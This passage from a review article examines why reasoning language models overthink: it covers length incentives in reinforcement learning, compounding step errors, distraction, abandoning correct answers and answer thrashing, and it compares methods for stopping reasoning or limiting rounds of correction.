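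This flaw can't directly explain extra steps in correct answers. When A is positive, the same division gives each token of a short answer more credit than each token of a long one. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also derives this result. Any effect on correct answers would have to be indirect, for example if a tendency to ramble carried over from problems the model gets wrong.

Self-checking can appear in a model's output before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek later trained with reinforcement learning to produce R1-Zero.

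A more general explanation is that the reward does not penalise length. Suppose a 500-token check corrects 1% of answers and makes no right answer wrong. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the check raises the average reward by 0.01, so training favours it. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the check's length would reduce the reward by 0.05, so the check would have to correct more than 5% of answers to raise the average.

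Some evidence fits this account. Li and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with three versions that other researchers had trained to reason more briefly. In the version with the shortest output, total output fell by 75% and checking fell by 85%. Checking also fell by a larger percentage than total output in the other two. Pressure to be brief can therefore reduce checking, but this does not prove that a lack of such pressure caused the checking.

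Since GRPO does not grade individual steps, a fifth confirmation of an answer gets as much credit as the step that found it. Lee, Dai and colleagues tried a method that gives full credit for first reaching a right answer and less for each repetition. Removing this feature from their method lowered average accuracy by only 0.7 points, and they don't report whether the number of repetitions changed. Equal credit is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of repeated checking.

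Step evaluators could worsen the problem if developers used them to supply rewards. If the reward were the sum of the step scores, every true repetition would increase it. Scoring a solution by its weakest step would remove that incentive. Lee and Yu tested only how evaluators score finished steps, so it is unknown whether such rewards have made any model's chains longer. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes a more direct way to reward usefulness, which divides the length penalty among the steps based on how much each one raises the model's probability of the right answer.

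## How further reasoning turns a right answer wrong

Most unnecessary steps use extra tokens without changing a right answer. In harmful overthinking, the extra steps turn a right answer wrong, as happened on about a fifth of the GPQA questions in Caldarella and colleagues' tests. Researchers have suggested that small mistakes may add up over many steps, that the model may lose track of its own working, or that irrelevant details may draw it away from the question. They have also suggested that it may reconsider a right answer and replace it.

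Researchers test these explanations by comparing longer reasoning with shorter reasoning. Some force the length, by asking for a certain number of tokens or by preventing the model from finishing. Others let the model stop on its own and compare its long chains with its short ones, but a long chain may just reflect a hard question or an early mistake. Forcing the length avoids both problems, although it can make a model behave in ways it otherwise wouldn't.

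Even among reasoning chains for the same question, length can strongly predict errors. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several chains for each question, leaving out any that hit the length limit. On maths benchmarks, the shortest chain was more accurate than a randomly chosen one by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points. Across all the benchmarks, the longest chain was less accurate than a random one by 5.4 to 18.8 points. Early mistakes could account for some of these gaps.

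### Mistakes that add up

Splitting a task into steps makes each step easier but adds chances to slip. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, turn this trade-off into a formula. Suppose a task consists of T operations, such as additions, and the model solves it in N steps. At each step, the model can set itself the wrong sub-problem, for example by miscopying a number, with probability σ. It can also give the wrong answer to the right sub-problem, with probability E. If one mistake anywhere ruins the result, accuracy is

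A(N) = α × [(1 − E) × (1 − σ)]^N

where α is a constant. Wu and colleagues assume that σ depends on the size of the whole task and not on the number of steps, while E shrinks as the steps get smaller. In their simplest version, E = T / (N × M), where M is the number of operations the model can handle in one step.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model has a 1% chance of miscopying something at every step. Its chance of a calculation error is 0.5% per step if it uses 12 steps, and quadruples whenever the steps double in size. The chance of completing all N steps without a mistake is then

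[(1 − 0.005 × (12/N)²) × 0.99]^N

| Steps | Expected calculation errors | Expected copying errors | Chance of success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 28 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 76 |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 84 |
| 24 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 76 |
| 48 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 61 |

With three steps, most of the risk comes from steps that are too big, while with 24 steps most of it comes from copying. Success peaks at nine steps, where the two risks are about equal.

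Wu and colleagues tested the idea on small GPT-2 models that they trained to add up lists of numbers. A control token set how many additions the model did per step, so the researchers could change the number of steps without changing the problem. On sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Harder sums needed more steps, and models with more layers did best with fewer steps. This is well-controlled evidence that too many small steps can lower accuracy, although the models were tiny and trained only on addition.

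The figures don't quite fit the formula. If every step has to succeed and nothing else affects accuracy, 89% over 12 steps implies an error rate of about 1.0% per step, and 68% over 24 steps implies 1.6%. The steps in the longer chain are simpler, so their error rate should be lower, but something about the chain seems to have made each step less reliable.

In the same experiment, Wu and colleagues started with a model that used all five chain lengths equally often, then trained it further, rewarding only right answers. The model came to prefer five steps, the most accurate length. This complicates the idea that chains grow because training does not penalise length, since extra steps that cause mistakes lower the reward anyway.

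For ordinary language models, the researchers collected 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard competition problems. The best length fell from 14 steps for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4 steps for one with 72 billion. For the larger model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 points more accurate than the longest ones. The true gap is probably smaller, because there were only a few solutions at each length and the researchers picked the best length after seeing the results.

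Other studies find a best reasoning length, though not in every case. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy peaked at an intermediate number of reasoning tokens across ten tasks and a range of models. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives a best length that shrinks as models become more capable. It found no clear best length on the hardest AIME problems, although longer reasoning could still lower accuracy.

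The step-error account explains why a long chain of reasoning is more likely to go wrong than a short one, but it explains little about what happens after the model reaches an answer. A model that adds 25 numbers one at a time doesn't have the total until the last step, so it has no right answer to lose before then. The formula also leaves out corrections, which real chains sometimes make. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as just another way of dividing up the task. When a model already has an answer and keeps reconsidering it, the two-rate formula for repeated prompting fits better, because it counts both corrections and losses of right answers.

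### Losing track of a long calculation

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose a reason later steps might be less reliable. When a model produces a token, a mechanism called attention determines how much weight each earlier token receives. As the chain grows, attention is spread over more text, and the line that holds the current state of the calculation may receive less of it.

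Their main test is a puzzle in which the model rearranges a list by swapping neighbouring items. The puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps needed, as found by a search program. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. Accuracy fell below half at a depth the researchers call the deterministic horizon, which was between 19 and 31 across twelve models.

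They describe the decline with an error rate that rises along the chain. For GPT-4o, the chance of a mistake at step d is

0.02 + 0.001 × d

so it is about 2% at the start and 5% by step 30. Adding up these rates gives a success rate of 50% at depth 22 and 34% at depth 30. A constant error rate of 2% would give 55% at depth 30. The researchers chose the numbers to fit GPT-4o's results, so the close match is not a separate test. But a rising error rate would also account for the odd figures from Wu and colleagues' adding models.

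This experiment compares easy puzzles with hard ones instead of varying the length of the reasoning chain on the same puzzle. A puzzle that needs 30 swaps would be harder even for a model that never lost track of anything. The researchers ran one test that kept the puzzles the same and used a prompt to encourage longer reasoning. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points, too little to distinguish from no change. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that extended reasoning caused the failures, though the prompt may not have lengthened the chains by much. Also, in 21% of the failed chains the researchers analysed, the model had stopped too early.

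The evidence about attention is also indirect. In five models with downloadable weights, accuracy was lower when attention was more spread out, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. Both quantities change with depth, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Guo and colleagues calculate that the measured spread explains only about 11% of the rise in the error rate. They attribute the rest to weaker attention on a few key tokens, but they did not measure this.

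Cutting Llama-3.3-70B's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 left its horizon at about 28, so the model was not running out of context. Training may not remove the limit. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 0.9 points after training on 5,000 ideal solutions, although a larger model or more data might have produced a larger gain.

Giving the models an exact solver raised accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps from 17–42% to 76–94%. The solver finds the whole sequence of swaps, so the models' errors without it could have come from poor bookkeeping, poor search or both. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be able to handle deeper puzzles.

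### Distraction and self-doubt

A model can also go wrong on a question that needs almost no calculation. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which they expected more reasoning to lower accuracy. In one test, they controlled the length of the reasoning by asking for a certain number of tokens or using a model's built-in settings. In another, they let the model choose the length, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning. Every question appears once at each rank, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain differences in accuracy between ranks.

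In the simplest task, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange and asks how many fruits you have. The researchers inserted up to five irrelevant passages between this information and the question. The passages were either statements with numbers or Python code, and the answer is always 2.

On the number passages, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with little reasoning to 85–90% with long reasoning. It fell whether the length was forced or left to the model, which makes this some of the best evidence that extra reasoning can itself do harm. On the code passages, forced reasoning lowered its accuracy to about 80%. The models' reasoning chains often focused on the irrelevant details, turned to the simple answer partway through, and then returned to the details.

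Other models behaved differently. With five number passages, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 70% of its shortest reasoning chains and 30% of its longest. Its accuracy didn't fall like this when the researchers controlled the length, so distraction may have caused the long chains rather than the reverse. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was mostly stable with the number passages, and forced reasoning improved it with the code passages.

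A question's resemblance to a well-known problem can distract a model. One prompt gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often recognised the birthday problem and started to solve that instead. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on such questions when made to reason for longer. Adding irrelevant passages tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3, presumably because the passages made the original problem harder to recognise.

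Gema and colleagues found a related shift when models predicted students' grades from data on their habits. Study hours correlated most strongly with the real grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Showing it other students' data and grades largely corrected this. The longer reasoning had given it time to find plausible reasons why sleep and stress might matter, and the examples let it see how much they actually did.

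The evidence for excessive self-doubt comes from 200 logic puzzles in which the model has to place people and their attributes in a grid. When the models chose how long to reason, longer chains were less accurate for Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The models usually worked through the clues in order in the shortest chains, while in the longest they often tested one arrangement after another and reconsidered deductions they had already made.

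Doubt may result from a mistake here. A model that has misread a clue will eventually meet a contradiction and have good reason to question its earlier steps. The results with forced length fit this reading, because they were much less consistent. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as it reasoned for longer. The results for o3 were mostly noisy, with a gain on the largest grids, and only DeepSeek-R1's accuracy clearly declined. Gema and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference, that an explicit budget may discourage aimless exploration.

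The researchers designed these tasks to expose failures, so the results don't show how common the failures are. On four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM8K, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer. One of the four, GSM-IC, adds irrelevant sentences to its problems, so distracting text doesn't always make long reasoning harmful.

### Reconsidering a right answer

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment when a model gives up a right answer. They controlled the length of its reasoning with budget forcing. If the model tried to finish before using up its budget, the software added the word "Wait" and made it continue. When the budget ran out, the software ended the reasoning and made the model answer. The researchers tested two models, s1-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on 60 AIME problems with budgets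 from 500 to 16,000 tokens.

| Budget (tokens) | DeepSeek-R1-32B (% right) | s1-32B (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2 | 24.8 |
| 2,000 | 37.8 | 33.2 |
| 4,000 | 46.5 | 41.8 |
| 8,000 | 53.8 | 47.1 |
| 12,000 | 55.8 | 47.6 |
| 16,000 | 54.9 | 45.8 |

For both models, the gains up to 12,000 tokens were more than ten times as large as the losses afterwards. On MATH-500, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest.

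The researchers then read 80 cases in which DeepSeek-R1-32B had changed a right answer to a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it had the right answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens it had started double-checking, raised the possibility that it had counted some cases twice, and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases, the model tried a second valid method and made a mistake carrying it out. In the last 10, the reasoning had degraded.

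These proportions describe only the failures. The same kind of reconsideration also corrects wrong answers, and a full account would have to count both.

Budget forcing may also have caused some of the doubt. A "Wait" inserted by the software works much like a user's "Are you sure?", which led many models to abandon right answers in the repeated-prompting experiments. The reversal in the counting example begins with "Wait", but the example doesn't show whether the model or the software added it.

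Zhou and colleagues tried to answer this objection with 312 cases in which the model had reasoned at length without being forced to. Accuracy fell from 54.2% at 6,000–8,000 tokens to 47.3% at 12,000–16,000, close to the figures for forced reasoning. But they don't mention controlling for difficulty, so harder problems could explain the drop.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. With 60 problems and one fixed answer per problem at each budget, accuracy can change only in steps of 1.7 points, so it could not have fallen by 0.9. The paper also reports 79 changes from right to wrong after 12,000 tokens and 24 from wrong to right. That would be a net loss of 55 right answers, but the model had only about 33 to lose. The cases that the researchers read by hand are more useful because they show that further reasoning does lead models from right answers to wrong ones, although they don't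 show how often this happens.

### Errors that differ between attempts

If long reasoning leads a model astray in a fairly random way, repeated attempts at the same question should end in different wrong answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, such as always choosing the same wrong option, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

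Suppose a model answers a four-option question ten times and is right four times. The table shows two ways the other six answers might be distributed and the value of the measure for each, using a version based on squared differences.

| The six wrong answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same option | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40 |
| Two for each wrong option | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60 |

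Accuracy and total error are the same in both rows. The errors in the second row are just harder to predict.

Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Errors were less consistent on questions that drew longer reasoning, but those questions were also harder, so they split the answers to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. On SWE-bench, where models fix bugs in real software, attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

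Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, raised accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An unusually long chain may therefore be a sign that an attempt has become unstable, while a larger budget gives the model more chance to correct itself. The researchers suggest that better backtracking explains the improvement, but they did not test this directly.

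The two halves had similar accuracy, whereas in *Don't Overthink it* the longest chains were much less accurate. *Don't Overthink it* compared the extremes, but splitting answers at the median puts many chains of nearly average length in both groups. The models and most of the questions also differed. Together, the results suggest that an ordinary amount of extra length is a weak sign of a wrong answer and an extreme amount is a stronger one.

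Errors that vary between attempts are also easier to reduce by averaging. When Hägele and colleagues combined several o4-mini answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Combining answers would therefore not remove a misconception that affects every attempt.

### Answer thrashing

A model can also work out the right answer, identify it as right and still repeatedly write a different one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, calls this "answer thrashing". In its example, the model has to find the area of a triangle. It reaches the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but writes 48. It comments "I keep writing 48 by accident" and switches between the two numbers many times. The final solution derives 24 but gives the answer as 48.

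The cause was a mistake in the training data's answer key, which listed 48 for this problem, so training had rewarded the model for the wrong answer. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found that a feature associated with saying "48" was already active while the model read the question, before it began reasoning. In this case, the long chain resulted from a conflict between a memorised answer and a correct calculation.

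Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, also reports thrashing over variable names in code, which wrong answer keys don't explain. Anthropic now suspects that memorised sequences of any kind can cause thrashing. The model usually recovers and gives the right output, but occasionally it abandons the attempt and returns something like an empty list.

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts. It was about 70% less frequent than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for the older model. Anthropic does not expect thrashing to occur at an appreciable rate in ordinary use. Even at 0.03%, it would be far too rare to explain the losses found on GPQA or AIME.

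### Accuracy at higher effort levels

Many commercial models have an effort setting that controls roughly how much they reason. Comparing a model's scores at different settings tests forced length, since the questions stay the same. On tasks with tools, however, a higher setting can also change how many actions the model takes, so a difference in scores may not come from the reasoning alone.

Claude Opus 4.8 had a lower pass rate at "max" effort than at "xhigh" on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Anthropic describes the higher effort settings as spending more tokens to get better results. The default is "high", and Anthropic recommends the next level, "extra" or "xhigh", for difficult tasks.

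Anthropic's later system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows similar dips. On the coding test FrontierCode Main, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did worse at max effort than at xhigh. On DeepSearchQA, which tests web research, Mythos 5 did worse at high effort than at medium, and Mythos Preview did worse at max than at high. Some dips will occur by chance when a company tests many models at many settings. It is also unclear whether the models reached right solutions and then abandoned them, or went wrong for another reason, such as taking on too much of the task at once.

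Across the full range of effort settings, the gains can be much larger than these dips. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the Fable 5 system card reports that FrontierCode scores rose from 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at max. Anthropic reports most benchmark results for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 at max effort, which suggests that it expects the highest setting to do well. It reports Terminal-Bench 4.0 at xhigh instead, possibly because max scored lower or because of cost or time limits.

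Long reasoning also helps on many hard questions outside coding. The two models in Zhou and colleagues' study roughly doubled their AIME scores before the small decline, and larger budgets raised GPQA accuracy in Hägele and colleagues' tests. In Ballon and colleagues' experiments, full reasoning chains produced much better results than no reasoning. These are averages, which can rise even when the model changes some right answers to wrong ones.

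Accuracy tends to dip at high reasoning settings, possibly for the same reason it can fall under repeated prompting. A model that is already right on most questions has few errors left to correct and many right answers to lose, so accuracy can fall even if reasoning does no more harm per question than before.

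## Deciding when to stop reasoning or asking again

It is often impossible to tell whether a model's answer to a particular question is right, so a stopping rule has to rely on something else, such as how hard the question seems, the model's confidence or an outside check.

### Three ways to limit a chain

Guan and colleagues measured overthinking by comparing the end of each reasoning chain with its best point. They also compared three kinds of stopping method. With routing, software decides before the model starts whether it should reason. With a token limit, software caps the length of the reasoning in advance. With early exit, software monitors the chain and ends it on a signal such as confidence.

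Early exit is the most flexible because it can treat two chains for the same question differently. In the fence example, all 16 answers were right after 60 tokens of reasoning, but only 3 were right at the end of the chain, after 80 tokens. Suppose the model also writes a slower chain for the same question, with 10 right answers out of 16 after 60 tokens and all 16 right at its end, after 100 tokens. The best each method can do is then:

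| Method | Best choice | Fast chain | Slow chain | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Reason to the end | 3/16 | 16/16 | 59 |
| One token limit for the question | 60 tokens | 16/16 | 10/16 | 81 |
| Early exit | 60 tokens for one chain, 100 for the other | 16/16 | 16/16 | 100 |

Guan and colleagues calculated the same kind of best case, which uses the measured accuracy at every point on every chain to choose where to stop, for their six models and 963 questions. Reasoning to the end gave the right answer 72.3% of the time.

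| Ideal method | Highest accuracy (%) | Token budget needed to match full reasoning (% of full length) |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | about 73 | 71.4 |
| A token limit for each question | about 76 | 35.0 |
| Early exit for each chain | about 81 | 14.2 |

The ranking of routing, token limits and early exit was certain in advance, because a token limit can reproduce any routing decision and early exit can reproduce any token limit. The main finding is the size of the gaps between them. Even perfect routing raises accuracy by less than one percentage point, so its main use is to save tokens.

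The 81% for early exit is the accuracy of full reasoning plus the 9 points that chains lost after their best point, so it includes the lucky answers counted in those 9 points. If chance accounts for about 2 of them, the ceiling is closer to 79%, still above the figure for token limits. Ideal early exit also requires knowing how each chain would have ended, which no signal partway through can fully reveal.

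Guan and colleagues then tested one published method of each kind. ThinkSwitcher predicts from the question how accurate the model will be with and without reasoning. Predictive Scheduling predicts a token limit. ThinkBrake, the early-exit method, compares the probability of the token that ends the reasoning with that of the most likely alternative, and stops the reasoning when the two are close.

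All three methods fell short of the ideal version of their own strategy. The researchers plot the gaps but don't state their size. Some of the shortfall may come from how they adapted the methods. For example, they trained Predictive Scheduling to predict the average position of the best points, which may be a poor limit. In the fence example, that average is 80 tokens, and by then the fast chain's answer is no longer right.

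### Why shortening is not a full remedy

Caldarella and colleagues tested a simple early-exit rule on models that handle images and text. They extracted an answer after every reasoning step and stopped the chain once the answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. They report that the rule cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking.

| Rule | Average steps | Accuracy (%) | Harmful overthinking (%) |
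|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 17.2 | 66.5 | 10.1 |
| Same answer for five steps | 8.9 | 64.3 | 18.4 |
| Same answer for two steps | 5.1 | 63.2 | 14.1 |

The reported increase in harmful overthinking is doubtful. By the researchers' definition, accuracy plus harmful overthinking equals the share of questions the model got right at some point. That share rises from 76.6% without early stopping to 82.7% with the five-step rule. Stopping a chain early can't add a right answer to it, so the share should have stayed the same or fallen. The rates may come from different runs or different ways of counting.

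The accuracy figures don't depend on that count. Perfect stopping would have raised accuracy by about 10 points, while this rule lowered it by 2 to 3. The model can repeat a wrong answer that it would have corrected later, as often happened in the test on date calculations.

Requiring confidence as well as repetition can prevent some of these mistakes. *TASR* (2026) describes a system that repeats a question, giving the model more documents each round. When the system stopped at the first repeated answer, about 3% of runs ended on a wrong answer before the key paragraph had arrived. Also requiring an estimated chance of being right above 25% turned about half of those into right answers. Confidence alone would also have failed in one of the paper's examples. The model's first answer, "Titus Andronicus", passed the 25% threshold, but the next paragraph led it to the right answer, "The Tempest".

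### The risk of too little reasoning

Methods that shorten every chain of reasoning can hurt performance on hard questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on easy and hard questions. The easy set has 1,460 questions, such as how many centimetres there are in a one-metre rod. The hard set has 610 puzzles and competition maths problems. The puzzles include only types on which a small reasoning model scored more than 10 points higher than a much larger model that answered directly.

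On the easy half, a wrong answer scores 0, and a right one scores

1 − (reasoning tokens / 1,000)

with a minimum of 0. A right answer after 250 tokens therefore earns 0.75. The hard half counts only accuracy. The overall score combines the two halves in a way that keeps it close to the lower one, so a model can't do well by always reasoning or never reasoning. The best overall score was 71.1%, from OpenAI's o3, though the models all date from 2025 or earlier.

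The table shows what reasoning added for one large model, and the results for two smaller models after training meant to shorten their reasoning. L1 rewards a model for answering correctly and keeping to a target length, and AdaptThink trains a model to choose whether to reason.

| Model | Easy: accuracy (%) | Easy: reasoning tokens | Hard: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 96.9 | 0 | 18.9 |
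| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 98.3 | 1,632 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 98.1 | 1,588 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-8B with L1 | 97.5 | 867 | 34.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.5 | 1,172 | 23.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with AdaptThink | 90.8 | 211 | 25.4 |

Reasoning barely improved the large Qwen model's accuracy on the easy questions but nearly tripled it on the hard ones. Five of the six combinations of model and method for shortening reasoning lost accuracy on the hard half, by up to 13.1 points. The exception used AdaptThink, possibly because AdaptThink can keep long reasoning for questions that need it.

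Routing by difficulty involved a similar trade-off. A published router that chose between the reasoning and direct modes of Qwen3 models cut reasoning on easy questions from an average of 1,544 tokens to 876, but accuracy on hard ones fell from 45.9% to 41.7%. An ideal router, given which half each question came from, would have used no reasoning on the easy half and lost no accuracy on the hard half, but real questions don't arrive in two such distinct groups.

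### Training on parts of a chain

Developers can try to train models to do less of the reasoning that leads to wrong answers, instead of shortening chains. *Know When to Stop* describes a method that splits each training chain wherever the model states an answer. Software finds these places by looking for phrases such as "the answer is", and the method then compares each stated answer with the reference answer.

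Suppose the fence chain states the correct answer, 5, after step two, repeats it after step three and ends with 4. Ordinary GRPO would penalise all four steps equally. Lee, Dai and colleagues give the first two steps weak credit because they led to the right answer, reward step three and penalise step four. The penalty can also increase along a segment that ends in a wrong answer. A chain that reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one scores higher than a chain that never reaches it, but this advantage shrinks the longer the chain continues after going wrong.

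The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model in several ways. Dr. GRPO is the version of GRPO that doesn't divide scores by answer length. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.9 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 55.65 |
| GRPO | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 56.95 |
| GRPO with a bonus for short right answers | 66.5 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 45.9 | 56.88 |
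| Dr. GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.13 |
| Dr. GRPO with segment scoring | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.45 |

Segment scoring raised average accuracy by 1.3 points over Dr. GRPO, but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 2.8 points. That drop is a weakness of the method, because AIME 2025 is where the researchers found models most likely to abandon a right answer. Segment scoring added to ordinary GRPO raised average accuracy by 0.5 points for this model, 1.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.1 for a 14-billion-parameter one.

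The method didn't save tokens, since its responses were within 0.03% of the length of Dr. GRPO's. However, phrases that mark a change of approach, such as "let me try another way", fell from 1.80 to 1.07 per chain. Simply rewarding brevity did no better than GRPO on average and left the model worse on AIME 2024 than before training.

All the benchmarks were mathematical, and the method works only if software can find and check answers partway through the reasoning. It might also teach a model to state fewer intermediate answers, in which case the scoring would miss changes of answer that still occur.

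### Several questions in one prompt

Putting several questions in one prompt can shorten reasoning without any training. Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, gave DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 between one and 15 questions at a time, always from the same dataset. With 15 questions per prompt, average reasoning fell from 2,950 tokens per question to 710, and accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%.

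Some of the accuracy gain came from questions that would otherwise have timed out without an answer. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked to join the last letters of five names, it reached the right answer early, then generated more than 5,000 tokens of doubts about accents and capital letters until the request timed out. When the same prompt also included similar questions, the model answered all of them briefly.

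The average gain also depends heavily on one dataset. On SciTab, a test of scientific claims, DeepSeek-R1 improved from 71% to 97%, which accounts for over a third of its total gain, while o1 went from 70% to 71%. Token savings are much more consistent, though for DeepSeek-R1 they ranged from 26% on engineering entrance exam problems to more than 90% on joining letters.

Asking the model directly to be brief worked less well. This is what happened on the Game of 24:

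| Prompt | DeepSeek-R1: accuracy (%) | DeepSeek-R1: tokens | o1: accuracy (%) | o1: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 97 | 2,301 | 96 | 2,361 |
| One question with a written token limit | 85 | 1,256 | 45 | 1,952 |
| One question with a written time limit | 96 | 1,424 | 89 | 2,125 |
| 15 questions | 95 | 171 | 96 | 246 |

The token limit made o1 much less accurate and cut its token use by only 17%. A milder instruction may be safer. When Aggarwal and colleagues told Qwen3 models not to overthink, the models reasoned 23% less on easy questions with no loss of accuracy, but their accuracy on hard questions fell by 1.1 points.

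Srivastava and colleagues suggest that sharing the context discourages long reasoning on any one question, or that a short first answer sets the style for the rest, but they did not test these explanations separately. Each prompt contained only one type of question, so it is unclear whether a mixed set would work as well.

### How many corrections to allow

In repeated prompting, the first correction usually brings most of the gain. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies corrections to long reasoning chains. A small classifier, called a gate, estimates whether a finished chain is right. If the chain looks wrong, another small network chooses a paragraph break at which to cut it. The software keeps the text before the cut, adds a new user message, "Resolve this concisely.", and has the model continue.

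Adding such text inside the model's own chain had little effect, but putting it in a new user turn often changed the direction of its reasoning. Even an empty user turn helped. One correction per flagged chain brought average accuracy across four models and six maths benchmarks to 55.3%, compared with 37.1% for ordinary chains.

Much of this gain probably came from getting the model to finish. The chains had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and many reached it before finishing. With double the limit, the advantage over ordinary chains fell to about 5 points for two Qwen3 models, and with triple the limit it disappeared. A third model still gained 7 points.

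In a separate experiment, Jeon and colleagues allowed the two Qwen3 models up to three corrections and compared two rules for accepting them. The strict rule kept a revision only if the gate scored it higher than the version before, and stopped once an answer repeated. The loose rule accepted every revision and always used all three rounds.

Most of the improvement under both rules came in the first round, after which the strict rule was ahead. Further rounds under the strict rule did not improve the results and sometimes lowered them slightly. Under the loose rule, the 4-billion-parameter model continued to improve through the third round, while the 8-billion-parameter model peaked in the second. With a perfect gate, the strict rule could never have lowered average accuracy, so this gate must sometimes have ranked a wrong answer above a right one. It ranked a right chain above a wrong one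 about 96% of the time.

*SEPAL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a team of models that revises its answers in response to a critic. The first round raised accuracy from 72.6% to 75.9%, which was 89% of the total gain over four rounds. After that round, 6.5% of answers had changed from wrong to right and 3.2% from right to wrong. The next three rounds raised those shares by 1.3 and 0.9 points, respectively. These later rounds helped on BoolQ but hurt on a set of hard reasoning problems.

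*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found even less benefit when a model kept revising its own work. The gains stopped after the first pass, and the paper recommends using the remaining computation for separate attempts or outside checks.

Many systems still stop after a fixed number of rounds. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) points out that this wastes computation on easy tasks, may end too soon on hard ones and ignores whether the last few drafts are essentially the same. It proposes measuring how much the meaning changes between drafts. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) recommends stopping once changes remain small, since a model may keep adjusting punctuation indefinitely. These rules can save money by avoiding further rounds once the text has stopped changing much, but the answer may still be wrong at that point.

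*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) uses a score from an outside check to decide when to stop. The system continues only while the expected improvement is worth the cost of another round. On a coding benchmark, this was significantly more cost-efficient than earlier stopping rules.

### A worked decision

Suppose a school administrator wants a timetable for 12 exams over five days. It must follow 14 rules, for example that physics can't be on Monday and that no pupil can have two exams at once. She would also like it to seem fair to the teachers who mark the papers.

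She puts all the rules in the first prompt, because models did much worse when users revealed a task over several turns. She also lets the model reason, with a high token limit. The puzzles in OptimalThinkingBench show how much accuracy a model can lose by answering directly, and Jeon and colleagues' results show the harm of setting the limit too low.

The administrator checks the timetable outside the model, using a short script that tests each rule separately. She doesn't ask the model whether the timetable is valid because GPT-4 rejected nearly all of its own correct colourings in the graph experiment, although newer models may be more reliable. The script can test only the rules it contains, so she also checks that they match what she meant.

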